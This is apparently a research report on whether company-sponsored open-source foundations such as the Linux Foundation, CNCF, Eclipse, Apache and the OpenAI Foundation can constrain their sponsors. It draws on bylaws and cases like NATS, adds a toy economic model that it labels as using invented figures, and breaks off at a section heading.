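# Do company-sponsored open-source foundations ever constrain their sponsors?

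## What these foundations are, and what counts as constraining a sponsor

An open-source foundation is a nonprofit that holds the assets or rules of a shared software project, such as its name, web address, bank account, and process for getting a vote. Many exist because a company gave away software. Google started Kubernetes, which runs programs across large groups of machines, and moved it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) when version 1.0 came out. IBM released the code of Eclipse, a set of tools for programmers, and formed the consortium that later became the Eclipse Foundation. Blockchain developers and AI companies have since paired companies with nonprofits that may hold a treasury or a controlling vote.

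People who run foundations often describe them as a check on companies. *Growing Open Source Projects with a Stable Foundation* (Michlmayr, 2021) quotes Mike Milinkovich, the Eclipse Foundation's executive director, calling his organization "institutionally mandated to resist those who try to redefine what openness means". Skeptics speak of "vanity foundations". The software researcher Dirk Riehle discusses that charge in *Does the incorporation type matter to open source foundations?* and thinks it is true in only a few instances. The factual question behind this disagreement is whether a foundation has ever made its sponsor do something other than what the sponsor wanted. A sponsor here is a company that founded, funds or staffs the foundation, or gave it a project, and that has a commercial stake in the foundation's decisions.

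The question is hard because the foundation often depends on the company it would have to refuse. The Linux Foundation, for example, hosts the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and is the parent of the CNCF. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), it expected revenue of about $311 million that year, including $133 million from memberships and donations. Of its 23 listed directors, 18 are listed with a company, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft. When Google renewed its top-tier membership, its representative said in a Linux Foundation announcement that the renewal was about "taking a more active leadership role", and looked forward to joining the board. The Linux Foundation's stated principle is that money buys no say over a project's technical direction. This protects decisions about code, but it probably does less to protect a decision to sue a member or spend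 money against one, because the organization and its board make those decisions.

At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the dependence is larger. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. At the end of 2025, the foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The foundation gave out about $41 million in grants that year. Nearly everything it owns would lose value if it stopped the company from doing something profitable.

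### Licenses, names and forks

Software is open source when its license, the legal permission that comes with the code, lets anyone use it, change it and pass it on. The usual standard is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), under which a license must allow modified versions and may not shut out any field of use, business included. Anyone may therefore copy the code and develop it separately, usually under a new name. That is a fork. (Programmers also use the word for a temporary copy that someone makes in order to send improvements back. The kind that matters for disputes is the lasting, competing one, often called a hard fork.)

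A trademark is a legal right in a name or logo, and open-source licenses generally grant rights to the code but not the name. The Open Source Definition allows a license to require that modified versions use a different name. So when the software company Grafana forked Cortex, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) project, it called its version Mimir, and Cortex continued at the CNCF under its original name.

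Relicensing means changing the legal terms for later versions of a project. In August 2023, HashiCorp moved Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud services, to the Business Source License, which lets people read the code but requires the company's permission for many commercial uses. Code under that license can take up to four years to become open source. The versions already released kept their old terms, and less than four weeks later a group of users launched a fork, OpenTofu, under the Linux Foundation. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster 2024) counts about 18 projects that companies have moved off open-source licenses since 2018. Foster notes that a company can do this only if it controls the project's governance and has sufficient rights in the code. It often gets those rights through a contributor license agreement, a contract in which outside developers grant the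 company rights in what they write.

A foundation matters because it can take control of some of these things from the company. Michlmayr lists what foundations commonly hold for a project: money, servers, trademarks and domain names. Many also control the official code repository, the account through which changes enter the version that everyone downloads. However, Mike Dolan (2023), the Linux Foundation's senior vice president, explains in *How open source foundations protect the licensing integrity of open source projects* that developers in most of the foundation's projects keep the copyright in their contributions and license them on the project's terms. In a minority of projects, contributors sign an agreement with the foundation.

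Some foundations own less than their names suggest. "Linux" is a registered trademark of Linus Torvalds, who wrote the first version of the kernel, rather than of the Linux Foundation. No foundation can withhold code that it has already published under an open license. In 2025 Synadia, the company behind the messaging software NATS, tried to take that project out of the CNCF. According to the CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025), the foundation replied that Synadia was free to fork the project and sell a proprietary version under another name. The foundation could still refuse to give up the name, the web address and the repository.

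### Three arrangements

Legal form is a poor guide to how these foundations relate to companies. In the United States, most are either public charities, under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, or trade associations, under section 501(c)(6), which advance the common interests of member companies. Riehle argues that this choice matters little compared with actual governance. His example is Eclipse, which began as a trade association but whose work he finds not fundamentally different from that of the Apache Software Foundation, a charity. (Eclipse moved its legal home to Belgium in 2021.) The writer Nadia Asparouhova goes further in *Governance without foundations*, calling a foundation little more than a tax designation, with nothing inherently neutral about it. Tax status still matters in one respect, because a charity's assets must serve the public and may not enrich insiders. A sponsor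 that wants its gift back may therefore face a legal obstacle before the board objects.

Who pays, and who can remove whom, tells more. On that basis three arrangements recur.

Some foundations are associations that many companies fund. The Linux Foundation, with nearly 2,000 members, is the clearest case. Eclipse began at IBM and later became one. OpenStack, cloud software that rival firms build together, once had its own foundation and is now listed as a Linux Foundation project. A single sponsor can still dominate one project inside an association, as Synadia did with NATS, but it holds few of the seats on the body that would have to refuse its demands.

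**Some foundations are paired with one company.** The Zcash Foundation, a charity, works alongside the Electric Coin Company, which created the cryptocurrency Zcash. The Ethereum Foundation, a Swiss nonprofit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, fits this description less well because several companies build on Ethereum. When only one large company is involved, its influence tends to be established early. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), which covers 14 open language-model projects, describes company-sponsored grassroots projects in which the sponsor usually has a big influence and sometimes the final say. *The influence of sponsors on organizational structure of free software communities* (2020), based on three case studies, found that sponsors help to define the key roles that carry decision-making power. Neither paper examines a case in which a foundation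 refused its sponsor, but both suggest that a sponsor can influence decisions well before they come up by helping to decide who will make them.

**A nonprofit that owns or controls the company.** Zcash belongs here too, since a second nonprofit, Bootstrap, came to own the Electric Coin Company. OpenAI is the largest example. The activist Catherine Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share lets the OpenAI Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its 26 percent stake. On paper this is the strongest position a nonprofit can have. But according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a site run by critics of the company, all but two of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The company still counts as the sponsor, although the nonprofit came first, because the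 nonprofit's wealth comes from the company.

The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. In *Open Source Is Not One Thing*, Ouf and Hussein (2026) sort open-source projects into fourteen kinds, based on a light review of the research literature. They separate projects under a neutral foundation from projects that competing firms run together, because authority lies in different places, but they acknowledge that Kubernetes fits both. They also warn that a finding about one kind may not hold for another. The same caution applies to foundations, since an association's ability to refuse one of its thousands of members is weak evidence that a nonprofit can refuse its only corporate sponsor.

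### A test for constraint

A foundation constrains its sponsor when it uses its powers and the sponsor's conduct changes as a result. To show this, four things have to be true:

1. The sponsor had stated a course of action or begun it.
2. The foundation had a power that bore on that course, and used it.
3. The sponsor then acted differently.
4. The change lasted.

A foundation's general good influence does not count, because without a stated plan there is nothing to measure a change against. An open letter or a disappointed blog post does not count either, unless the foundation backs it with something it controls. A constraint is lasting only if the company did not later get the same thing by another route, and this condition is the easiest to overlook. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) describes how Buoyant, the company that sponsors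 the CNCF project Linkerd, put the stable release images behind a paywall and kept the rest of the project open. A company that had lost an argument over the license could reach much the same customers that way.

In the NATS dispute, Synadia proposed to leave the CNCF and relicense the software. The CNCF refused to hand over the domain name and repository, and asked the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's registrations. On May 1, 2025, the two announced that Synadia would assign those registrations to the Linux Foundation. To tell whether the change lasted, one has to look at what Synadia did after the announcement.

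This report gives each outcome one of four grades. Suppose a company wants to put a restrictive license on a database it gave to a foundation, and the foundation refuses. The plan is *blocked* if the company drops it, *reshaped* if the refusal forces the company to change it, and *delayed* if the company gets what it first wanted, only later. If the company carries on as intended, the foundation had *no effect*, no matter how strongly it objected. Exit, where the sponsor or its staff leave and continue the work elsewhere, gets one of the same four grades. A fork under a new name counts as reshaping if the company wanted the old name and the users attached to it. If the company never cared about the name, the foundation constrained it very little.

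### What else could have stopped the company

Companies also drop plans for reasons unrelated to a foundation. Four of these need checking in every case: the law, public anger, customers, and unpaid developers who might leave.

Dolan's article shows how hard they are to separate. He wrote in October 2023 that no project in a community-focused foundation had ever moved to a "source available" license, which lets people read the code but not use it freely. He is an interested party. He explains that developers and users would reject the change, that nonprofit law forbids a foundation to serve one company's benefit, that the change would hinder the software's spread, and that the project boards would reject it. Only the last of these is a decision that a foundation's governing bodies make. For the Linux kernel, he adds that so many people own pieces of the copyright that nobody could collect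 all the permissions, which would be true even if the Linux Foundation did not exist.

Companies with no foundation above them also back down. Elastic moved its search engine Elasticsearch off an open-source license in 2021, and Amazon responded with a fork called OpenSearch. Elastic added an open-source license again in August 2024, the month before OpenSearch moved to the Linux Foundation, so a foundation's refusal did not cause the reversal. Redis, a database company, moved off its open-source license in March 2024 and added one back about thirteen months later. The Linux Foundation had hosted the rival fork, Valkey, from its first days, but it had no power over Redis, so this was competition and does not count as a foundation constraining its sponsor.

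Government involvement complicates the OpenAI case in the same way. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the terms of the company's 2025 restructuring, and the nonprofit owes some of what it now holds to them. When a foundation and a regulator push in the same direction, it helps to know whether the company changed course before one of them acted, and whether similar companies without a foundation made the same change.

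### Refusals that leave no trace

The public record is a skewed sample of what foundations do. Weikert, Riehle and Barcomb (2019), in *Managing commercial conflicts of interest in open source foundations*, studied several foundations and found that they rely mainly on set mechanisms to prevent conflicts. Michlmayr describes some of these, such as screening new members and projects, limiting how many directors may come from one company, and barring key staff from also working for a member. If these succeed, a company that expects a refusal never makes the request or never donates the project, so there is no dispute to cite.

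Refusals may stay private, since foundations do not archive sensitive legal matters in public. In 2018 and 2019, for example, Synadia was in a trademark dispute with Major League Baseball over the name NATS, which is also short for the Washington Nationals. The CNCF rejected proposed settlement terms that would have limited the community's use of the name. It described this publicly in 2025, when it had fallen out with Synadia and needed the history for its case, and might not have done so otherwise.

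A foundation can give in to its sponsor as quietly as it can resist. When a board that the sponsor helped choose approves a plan without objection, outsiders cannot tell whether the board gave in or the plan was reasonable. The public record therefore misses cases of both resistance and surrender, and nobody knows in what proportion. The cases that do become public tend to involve a company determined to fight and a foundation willing to respond, and the fullest account often comes from the foundation, which has a reputation to protect.

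Foster's 2024 paper examines relicensings that led to a fork. Of the 18 or so projects relicensed since 2018, she found only five with a lasting fork, all resulting from decisions by three companies. Looking only at the forks would make resistance seem normal. Similarly, one well-documented dispute is enough to show that a foundation has constrained its sponsor, but a tally of wins and losses in such disputes does not show how likely the next foundation is to do so.

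## Theory: why a company funds a body that can refuse it, and when a refusal holds

Theory can help predict which foundations should be able to resist a sponsor. Some economists and legal scholars have explained why a company would pay for an organization that can refuse it. Organizational theorists have given reasons to expect that it will seldom refuse anything important.

### Why a company would give up control

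The simplest motive is cost. Riehle's article on the economics of foundations describes how several incompatible Linux desktops competed in the late 1990s, and none earned any money for the companies that shipped Linux. Red Hat, SUSE, IBM and HP stopped competing on the desktop and supported shared software instead. Companies also gain when software that they do not sell becomes cheap. A customer who pays nothing for an operating system has more to spend on the business application that runs on it. IBM's own operating system, OS/2, was losing to Microsoft's Windows, and by backing Linux IBM could hold down what Microsoft charged customers they shared.

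These savings explain why a company would pay for shared software, but not why it would let somebody else own the name and set the rules. The reason is the risk that other companies face when one firm owns the platform. Lee (2010), in *Organizing the Unorganized*, points out that businesses building on such a platform risk lock-in, because the owner can change the terms later and they cannot easily leave. Rivals therefore share an interest in having a nonprofit develop the platform. Lee interviewed thirteen officers of nonprofits and companies in the field, including Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation, who said the foundation speaks for the Linux platform and not for any single company, such as Red Hat or IBM.

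On this view, the sponsor gives up power and in return rivals invest in the project, because the sponsor can no longer turn it against them. If the foundation could never refuse the sponsor, rivals would have no reason to trust it. Riehle also mentions a less generous motive, which is that a company with a strong position in the foundation has a significant advantage over competitors who arrive later. I suspect most sponsors want a foundation that rivals consider neutral but that seldom inconveniences the sponsor.

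Unpaid developers need reassurance too. Milinkovich of Eclipse told Lee that some developers have no interest in contributing to a for-profit company. The Mozilla Foundation, which is behind the Firefox browser, put its commercial work into a company that it wholly owns. The foundation's executive director told Lee that this left no straightforward way to sell part of the company to private owners. He thought that if the company had private shareholders, volunteers would have asked why they were working for somebody else's gain.

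### Whether the nonprofit form makes the promise believable

A company could put all these promises in a contract. The standard explanation for using a nonprofit instead is contract failure, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed in 1980. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, explain it with the example of a hospital. A patient in an emergency cannot shop around or judge the treatment, so a hospital with shareholders could overcharge or cut corners. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, a rule lawyers call the non-distribution constraint. Its managers therefore have less to gain from cheating the patient.

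The argument carries over to software fairly well. A developer who contributes code, or a rival that builds on it, cannot foresee everything the project's owner might do over the next ten years or write a contract that covers it. An owner that cannot pay out the proceeds has less reason to sell the name or charge for access. But this limit changes only the foundation's motives. The sponsor still has shareholders, so its promise becomes more believable only as far as it has handed the foundation something that matters.

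Scholars dispute the argument even for hospitals. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) points out that nonprofit managers can still gain from cheating, because poor work takes less effort. Adopting the form is also no harder for an untrustworthy provider than for a trustworthy one, so the form is a poor signal of quality. Ira Mark Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) objects that contract failure suits nonprofits funded by donations but confuses the analysis of those that serve their own members. Trade associations such as the Linux Foundation serve their members, who receive no dividends but profit from the shared software through their own products. In these associations, the ban on payouts probably matters less than the fact that rival members watch one another.

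Hwang and Lund think contract failure explains too little, since nonprofits also control breweries and furniture makers, whose customers can easily judge what they buy. They argue that a definite purpose can partly replace shareholders by giving managers direction and motivating staff. This is only partly encouraging for foundations, because they have no shareholders who could dismiss directors, whether for turning down money or for giving in to the sponsor.

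### Independence and the go-between

The ban on payouts does not settle who makes a foundation's decisions. O’Mahony (2007), in *The governance of open source initiatives*, studied that question in four large communities (Apache, Debian, GNOME and the Linux Standards Base), using observation, project documents and more than 80 informants. She identified five principles of community management:

1. Independence from any one sponsor, in money, in decisions and in who answers to whom.
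2. Pluralism, which means room for competing approaches and points of view.
3. Representation of contributing members in decisions that affect everyone.
4. Decentralized decision-making, so that no one organization holds all the decision rights.
5. Freedom for people to join in and contribute on their own terms.

In practice, independence meant that a paid developer who changed employers kept the right to alter the code. GNOME also provided for a director to step down if people from one firm won a majority on its board.

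These four communities do not show that a company will grant such independence to a project it started. O'Mahony also describes her study with Joel West of 12 projects founded by companies. Most developed their software in the open, but only two let the wider community decide when to release a new version. A sponsor that does give up control may wait a long time for the benefit. Eclipse needed more than four and a half years to attract a varied group of developers.

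O'Mahony and Bechky (2008), in *Boundary Organizations*, describe foundations as go-betweens. In the four open-source projects they studied, communities and firms had divergent interests but cooperated by creating an organization between them to handle governance, membership, ownership and control over production. A go-between has some power over a company that cannot reach the developers without it. It also has a reason to settle disputes quietly, since it is of little use to the developers once the company has left.

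### Whoever pays decides

Resource dependence is the theory that an organization comes to obey whoever controls the resources it needs. The organizational theorist Jeffrey Pfeffer defined power as the capability to overcome resistance in reaching a goal, and Prattico (2012), in *Governance of Open Source Software Foundations*, notes that he counted material resources among its sources. A foundation's resources are mostly fees, donated engineering time and people willing to serve on its board. Directors who know where next year's budget comes from may avoid proposing a refusal even if the sponsor never threatens anyone.

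Sponsors can also depend on the foundation. *Institutions of participation* (Muegge, 2011), a case study of Eclipse, describes resource dependence as part of what ties the foundation to the companies around it. Member companies that build products on Eclipse need the foundation to maintain the platform, and a foundation that many companies need can risk displeasing one of them.

Prattico tried to find where power lies in six foundations by running their bylaws through software that groups words which occur near each other. Power clustered around the executive director at Eclipse and mostly around the board at Apache. Prattico says the method does not explain why. It also could not have detected the power that resource dependence describes, since it measures patterns of wording and not who pays. Xie's earlier classification, which Prattico builds on, comes closer by separating foundations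 where contributors earn their votes by merit from "sponsor-dominated" ones, where company employees have the greater say.

In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Autonomous vs Sponsored Open Source Community*, West and O'Mahony write that even the nonprofits supporting independent communities "have little authority over their members". If they are right, a foundation cannot order a company to do anything and can only withhold what it owns.

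### The dispute over crypto foundations

In crypto, a foundation often holds a network's treasury while a separate company writes the software. Miles Jennings argued against this arrangement in *The end of the foundation era in crypto*, published by a16z crypto in June 2025. He is head of policy and general counsel at a16z crypto, part of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and advises the companies it invests in. He therefore has an interest in rules that favor developer companies, although the firm's disclaimer describes the views as his own.

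Jennings thinks many foundations exist because of US securities law. Regulators looked at how far a network still depended on its founders' efforts, and so founders moved the work, at least formally, to an "independent" nonprofit. He says that most set-ups cost upwards of $500,000 and take several months. Teams that used to work together then have to ask whether they may share a Slack channel or attend the same offsite. The foundation sells tokens and spends the money with no profit figure to show whether it spent well. Its staff receive cash and tokens but no company shares, which Jennings believes gives them weaker and shorter-term incentives. He would rather have ordinary companies, bound to token holders by contracts that allow them to claw back payments, by shared network revenue, and by limits on selling tokens until the network matures. (Uniswap, a crypto trading system, has since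 merged its foundation into its development company.)

Most of this concerns efficiency. A ban on shared Slack channels slows a company down without changing what it sets out to do, so it is not a constraint in the sense used here. But Jennings also complains that many foundations control treasury keys and the right to upgrade the network, with little accountability to token holders. A foundation with that control could block much of what its company wants to do, so this complaint implies that some foundations have too much power. He also concedes that a company might design upgrades to favor its own shareholders over token holders, a conflict that a foundation could police. His contracts could police it only if scattered token holders organized well enough to negotiate and enforce them.

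Rooz (2025), in *Foundations Aren't the Problem*, replied the same month. He agrees that many foundations are "decentralization theater", but considers them a symptom of projects that one company really controls. He says foundations work where control is truly spread out, citing the Ethereum Foundation and the Linux Foundation. He too has an interest, because he runs Digital Asset, a company invested in the Canton Network, whose foundation is his other example of success.

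The two disagree less than their titles suggest, since both expect little from a foundation when the company keeps control. Lawyers consulted for Blockworks' *Do crypto teams still need offshore foundations?* were split on whether founders still need an offshore foundation. Tyler Harttraft called a foundation outside the US the only reliable option for legal and tax certainty, while David Otto said the perceived need had generally gone, apart from tax benefits in some places. Either way, a founder who wants a foundation for tax purposes has no particular reason to give it power over the company.

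### A small model, with invented numbers

Whether a refusal holds depends largely on what the sponsor loses by leaving. Suppose that the sponsor would gain an amount *G* from an act that the foundation forbids, such as putting a paid license on the project under its existing name. If the foundation refuses, the sponsor can drop the plan and gain nothing. Or it can leave and do the same thing under a new name. It then keeps a share *s* of the gain and pays a moving cost *m* for new branding, lawyers and lost time, so leaving is worth *sG* − *m*. Without the foundation it would have had all of *G*. The refusal therefore costs it

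*G* − (*sG* − *m*) = (1 − *s*)*G* + *m*.

This is the foundation's hold on its sponsor, and it is worth at most *G*. It reaches that maximum if *m* is larger than *sG*, because the sponsor would lose money by leaving and so drops the plan.

All the figures below are invented. In the first case users trust the name and stay with it. In the second, the developers work for the sponsor, and users follow them.

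| | Users stay with the name | Staff and users follow the company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the forbidden act, *G* | $10 million | $10 million |
| Share kept after leaving, *s* | 30% | 95% |
| Moving cost, *m* | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| What leaving is worth, *sG* − *m* | $1 million | $9.3 million |
| The foundation's hold, (1 − *s*)*G* + *m* | $9 million | $0.7 million |

In the first case the refusal removes nine-tenths of what the sponsor wanted. The sponsor may still leave for the remaining $1 million, and the plan would then count as reshaped. If moving cost $4 million instead of $2 million, the sponsor would lose $1 million by leaving, and the foundation would have blocked the plan. In the second case the sponsor leaves with almost everything, and the foundation keeps a name that few people use.

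Even a foundation with a strong hold on its sponsor should refuse it only if what the refusal protects is worth more to the foundation than the income it would lose. Suppose the foundation would give up $4 million to keep the whole project open, and the same share *s* of the project follows a departing sponsor. In the first case, a refusal saves 70 percent of the project, which is worth $2.8 million to the foundation. If twelve companies contribute equally to a budget of $6 million, refusing one of them costs $0.5 million, so the foundation should refuse. If the sponsor pays the whole $6 million, the foundation should give in, although its hold on the sponsor is just as strong. In the second case, the part of the project that a refusal saves is worth only $0.2 million, so the foundation should give in even with twelve funders.

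The model may also explain why a sponsor would hand over such power. If the hold is $9 million and the sponsor has a one-in-ten chance of ever wanting to do the forbidden act, the gift costs it $0.9 million on average, which is worthwhile if rivals' trust is worth more. For a company that already plans to change the license, the same gift costs the full $9 million. Giving away a valuable name can therefore show good faith in a way that adopting a nonprofit form cannot.

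Conflicts arise when the sponsor's plans change after the donation. This should happen most often to companies that have little to sell except the project itself. IBM sold other things that became more valuable as Linux spread, so it had little to gain from restricting Linux.

The model leaves out two important facts. A sponsor that chooses the directors can replace them to avoid a refusal, and a charity's directors may have a legal duty to refuse, whatever the consequences for themselves. The model also puts a money value on openness, which no real board does.

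### What to expect from the cases

If the model is roughly right, a foundation should do best when it holds something that a departing sponsor cannot copy, such as a trademark, a web address, a treasury or a controlling vote. Code under an open license does not qualify, and a name qualifies only if users care about it.

A foundation should be more likely to refuse a sponsor if it has several funders. The size of the largest contribution, including engineers lent for free, matters more than the number of members. A foundation with a thousand members could still be reluctant to refuse one that provides a third of its budget.

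Independent income should help in the same way, provided that it continues during a dispute with the sponsor. An endowment of shares or tokens whose value depends on the sponsor's success does not meet this condition, however large it is.

Finally, refusals should hold better when the people who understand the software are unlikely to leave with the sponsor. Where the sponsor employs nearly all the developers, *s* is probably close to 100 percent, regardless of the charter's terms on the name. A foundation can reduce *s* by paying key developers itself. The Linux Foundation did this, as Lee notes, when it hired Linus Torvalds to work on Linux full time.

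It would count against these predictions if a foundation successfully refused its only funder, even though that funder employed its developers. It would also count against them if an association with many funders and a well-known trademark let one sponsor do as it liked. The cases may not show which condition matters most, because a large association tends to meet several of them at once.

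## Charters and contracts: the powers foundations hold on paper

The large open-source foundations publish their bylaws, charters and fee lists, which show what each foundation could withhold from a sponsor and whose votes that would require.

### The Linux Foundation

The Linux Foundation sells seats on its board. Under its bylaws of March 2024, each company in the top membership class, Platinum, appoints one director, up to a maximum of twenty. Gold members together elect three directors and Silver members elect one. The board can add up to five more, one of whom represents the Technical Advisory Board, which kernel developers elect. A full board would have 29 directors, 24 of them from member companies.

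The board sets the dues. Platinum members paid $500,000 a year in 2016, according to Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board*, an article about the foundation's decision that year to stop letting individual members elect directors. (The OpenInfra Foundation, which looks after OpenStack, has a class of individual members beside its paying classes.)

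A Platinum seat belongs to the company, which can replace its director at any time by written notice. A director who leaves the company loses the seat immediately. Oregon law, which governs the foundation, requires directors to act in the foundation's best interests, but a company can quickly remove a director who votes against its wishes. The bylaws limit each corporate group to two directors.

A majority of directors can expel any member, including a sponsor, for any reason after fifteen days' notice and a hearing, and the bylaws rule out an appeal to the courts. An expelled company loses its director and has no claim on the foundation's property. However, the bylaws do not stop directors from voting on their own employer's expulsion. The conflict-of-interest rule covers only transactions, and a deal with a director's company can stand without the disinterested directors' approval if it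 is fair to the foundation. The board may adopt stricter rules in a separate policy.

The same directors can rewrite the bylaws by majority vote, which takes fifteen votes on a full board. The Platinum companies alone have twenty. Members have a say only if a change would reduce their class's right to vote.

### Why a kernel maintainer's refusal does not count

The bylaws give the board no say over what enters the Linux kernel. Developers send proposed changes to maintainers, each of whom looks after one part of the kernel, such as networking or a file system. Maintainers can reject any company's code, including a Platinum member's, and they pass the changes they accept up to Linus Torvalds, who decides what goes into the official version.

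Michlmayr found that several foundations separate how the organization is run from how the software is run. The Linux Foundation's principle is that money does not give a company a say in technical decisions. A company could still gain influence by paying engineers to contribute, since some of them may become maintainers.

Suppose a chip company with a Platinum seat at the Linux Foundation submits a driver to the kernel, a maintainer rejects it as badly written, and the company rewrites it. The maintainer changed what the company did, but the foundation did not constrain the company, because none of the foundation's powers applied to the decision. Torvalds began Linux in 1991, and its maintainers had this authority before the foundation was formed in 2007 and would keep it if the foundation closed.

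The foundation pays Torvalds, which probably helps the project by making it easier for him to turn down any one company. But that does not show what the foundation's directors would do if a member company wanted something that only they could refuse, such as the use of a name. Maintainers also reject code every day, and counting those rejections as acts of the foundation would make it look far stronger than it is.

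### The CNCF's claim on a project's name

The Linux Foundation, the CNCF's parent, holds the CNCF's money and charges a fee for accounting and operations. It has since set up other bodies within its own structure, including the Agentic AI Foundation.

Under the December 2023 version of the CNCF's charter, which dates from 2015, each Platinum member appoints one representative to the Governing Board. Gold members get one for every five companies and Silver members one for every ten, up to three for each class. Four more seats go to the chair of the Technical Oversight Committee, the chair of a users' advisory board, and two developers from the projects. The charter sets no price for a seat, but it allows the board to offer a startup with revenue under $50 million a Platinum membership at the Silver rate for up to five years.

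A seat for the technical side can still go to a company employee. The foundation's *Governing Board* page lists a chair who represents Kubernetes and works at Red Hat.

The Governing Board decides on budgets, marketing and trademark policy and makes no technical decisions, apart from helping to set the foundation's scope. The eleven-member Technical Oversight Committee approves new projects and can remove existing ones, while each project keeps its own maintainers. But the Governing Board, made up mostly of paying members, elects six of the eleven committee members. Companies that use the software elect two, project maintainers elect one, and the committee chooses the last two itself. The charter limits any one corporate group to two committee members, which protects a project better against a single sponsor than against the large members acting together.

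The most important clause for a sponsor requires a project that joins to transfer ownership of its trademark and logo to the Linux Foundation. CNCF explains in its post on the NATS dispute that the transfer is meant to stop a company from later using trademark rights to regain control of a project.

CNCF projects normally release their code under the permissive Apache License, which lets a company build a closed product from the code. A company that gave away its project can therefore still sell a restricted version, but because of the clause, only under a new name. If the company had kept the trademark, it could have put the restrictive license on its next release under the old name, and most users might hardly have noticed.

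The charter also makes it harder to relicense the official project, since a license other than Apache needs the Governing Board's approval. The CNCF board's email resolutions of May 2025 include such a request for gRPC-Rust, a software library that lets programs communicate.

The trademark clause mentions neither web addresses nor the account that holds the official code, although the CNCF manages both for some projects. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write. Two-thirds of the Governing Board can amend the charter, provided the change does not harm the Linux Foundation or conflict with its purposes. The board used this power twice in mid-2025, to set license terms for technical standards and to start a program for contributors from user companies. The CNCF's minutes record the second vote as unanimous. A later board could probably drop the trademark rule for new projects, but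 the Linux Foundation would still own the names it already had.

### What IBM gave up at Eclipse

From November 2001 IBM ran Eclipse with a consortium of other software companies. The consortium's *OLD bylaws*, in the Eclipse Foundation's archive, describe a board of "Stewards" who appointed its secretary. Competitors had reason to see the arrangement as IBM's. In early 2004 the consortium became an independent nonprofit with its own staff, and Mike Milinkovich became its executive director that year.

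IBM gave up its special position and became one of several leading members, each with one director. It also gave up authority over the license. As steward of the project's first license, IBM could publish new versions of it. The Eclipse Foundation replaced that license with the Eclipse Public License, and the foundation's bylaws now leave new versions to its board. IBM's engineers went on writing much of the code. IBM made these changes voluntarily, so this is not a case of constraint, but the changes created a body that could later refuse IBM something.

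By 2025 IBM had only modest formal power at the Eclipse Foundation, which allows a group of related companies just one director from the top membership class. IBM owns Red Hat, so the two count as one group. In April 2025, according to the foundation's minutes, IBM appointed a non-voting observer because another company in its group already had the director's seat. In September Red Hat appointed an observer under the same rule.

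The top class, Strategic membership, costs between €30,000 and €300,000 a year, depending on the company's revenue, according to the Eclipse Foundation's membership page. The fee buys a seat on the board and another on a technical body, the Architecture Council. A Strategic member must also assign at least two full-time developers to Eclipse projects, at its own expense. This helps the projects, but a member that leaves can take its developers with it.

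The next class, Contributing members, pays at most €25,000 and elects representatives to the board. Committers, the individual developers with the right to change a project's code, also elect representatives but pay nothing. As at the Linux Foundation, a seat that a company buys stays with the company. When Microsoft's director resigned in December 2025, the Eclipse Foundation's board unanimously accepted another person to represent Microsoft.

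Committers control the code day to day, and committees oversee groups of projects. The foundation manages the projects' trademarks and hosts their code and downloads.

Eclipse differs most from the Linux Foundation in who can change the rules. Its board cannot amend the bylaws alone. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Convening Notice to the Extraordinary Meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast by Strategic and Contributing members, and each member has one vote, whether it pays a few thousand euros or €300,000. The foundation's *A message from the Executive Director* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 304 member organizations were Strategic members in March 2026, so the biggest payers probably cannot rewrite the bylaws by themselves. Committers may attend the meeting but cannot vote.

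### Individuals only at Apache

The Apache Software Foundation, a charity that began around a web server and now hosts nearly 300 projects, sells no board seats. Its members are individuals whom existing members nominated and voted in. The members elect the nine directors every year, and a majority of members can remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason.

Companies can sponsor the Apache Software Foundation for between $6,000 and $125,000 a year. The benefits listed in *Our Sponsorship Program* are mostly logos, joint publicity and conference discounts. In *The ASF @ 15*, an anniversary article, the foundation writes that sponsorship "does not buy influence" over it or its projects. The top fee is about 4 percent of an annual budget of a little over $3 million, so the foundation could afford to lose any one ordinary sponsor. Larger gifts could change that. *ASF Sponsorship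 2026* describes a $10 million program on responsible AI that began in April 2026 with $1.5 million from the AI company Anthropic. That gift equals about half a year's budget, and it does not come with a seat either.

Each Apache project has its own management committee, which approves every release and decides technical matters. The Apache Software Foundation's *How it works* explains that a role at Apache belongs to the person and is "not tied to your job". An employer whose engineer leaves therefore cannot name a successor, whereas Microsoft was able to replace its director at Eclipse.

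Company money still reaches the projects. The foundation pays nobody to write code, and many contributors do their Apache work on a company's payroll. A company could therefore fill a committee with its own staff, even if each of them earned a place on merit. Apache relies mostly on judgment to prevent this. Under its policy on project independence, the board may look more closely at a committee dominated by people from one employer. Apache's training material on *Vendor Neutrality* advises new projects to avoid majority control by a single employer. A fixed limit would be hard to apply, because a company could exceed it by hiring someone already on the committee.

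The Apache Software Foundation's bylaws go further than the guidelines. They let the board dissolve a project's committee at any time, or remove any of its members when the board thinks this is best for the foundation. A sponsor that had gained control of a project could lose it in a single board vote.

The ban on companies is a policy, which is usually easier to change than a bylaw. The bylaws allow the members to admit a "person or entity", and either the board or the members can amend the bylaws after fifteen days' notice.

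The Apache Software Foundation holds its projects' trademarks, web addresses and code repositories, according to the foundation's page on its legal framework. Authors keep their copyright but give the foundation a permanent right to distribute the code.

### Zaitsev's two conditions

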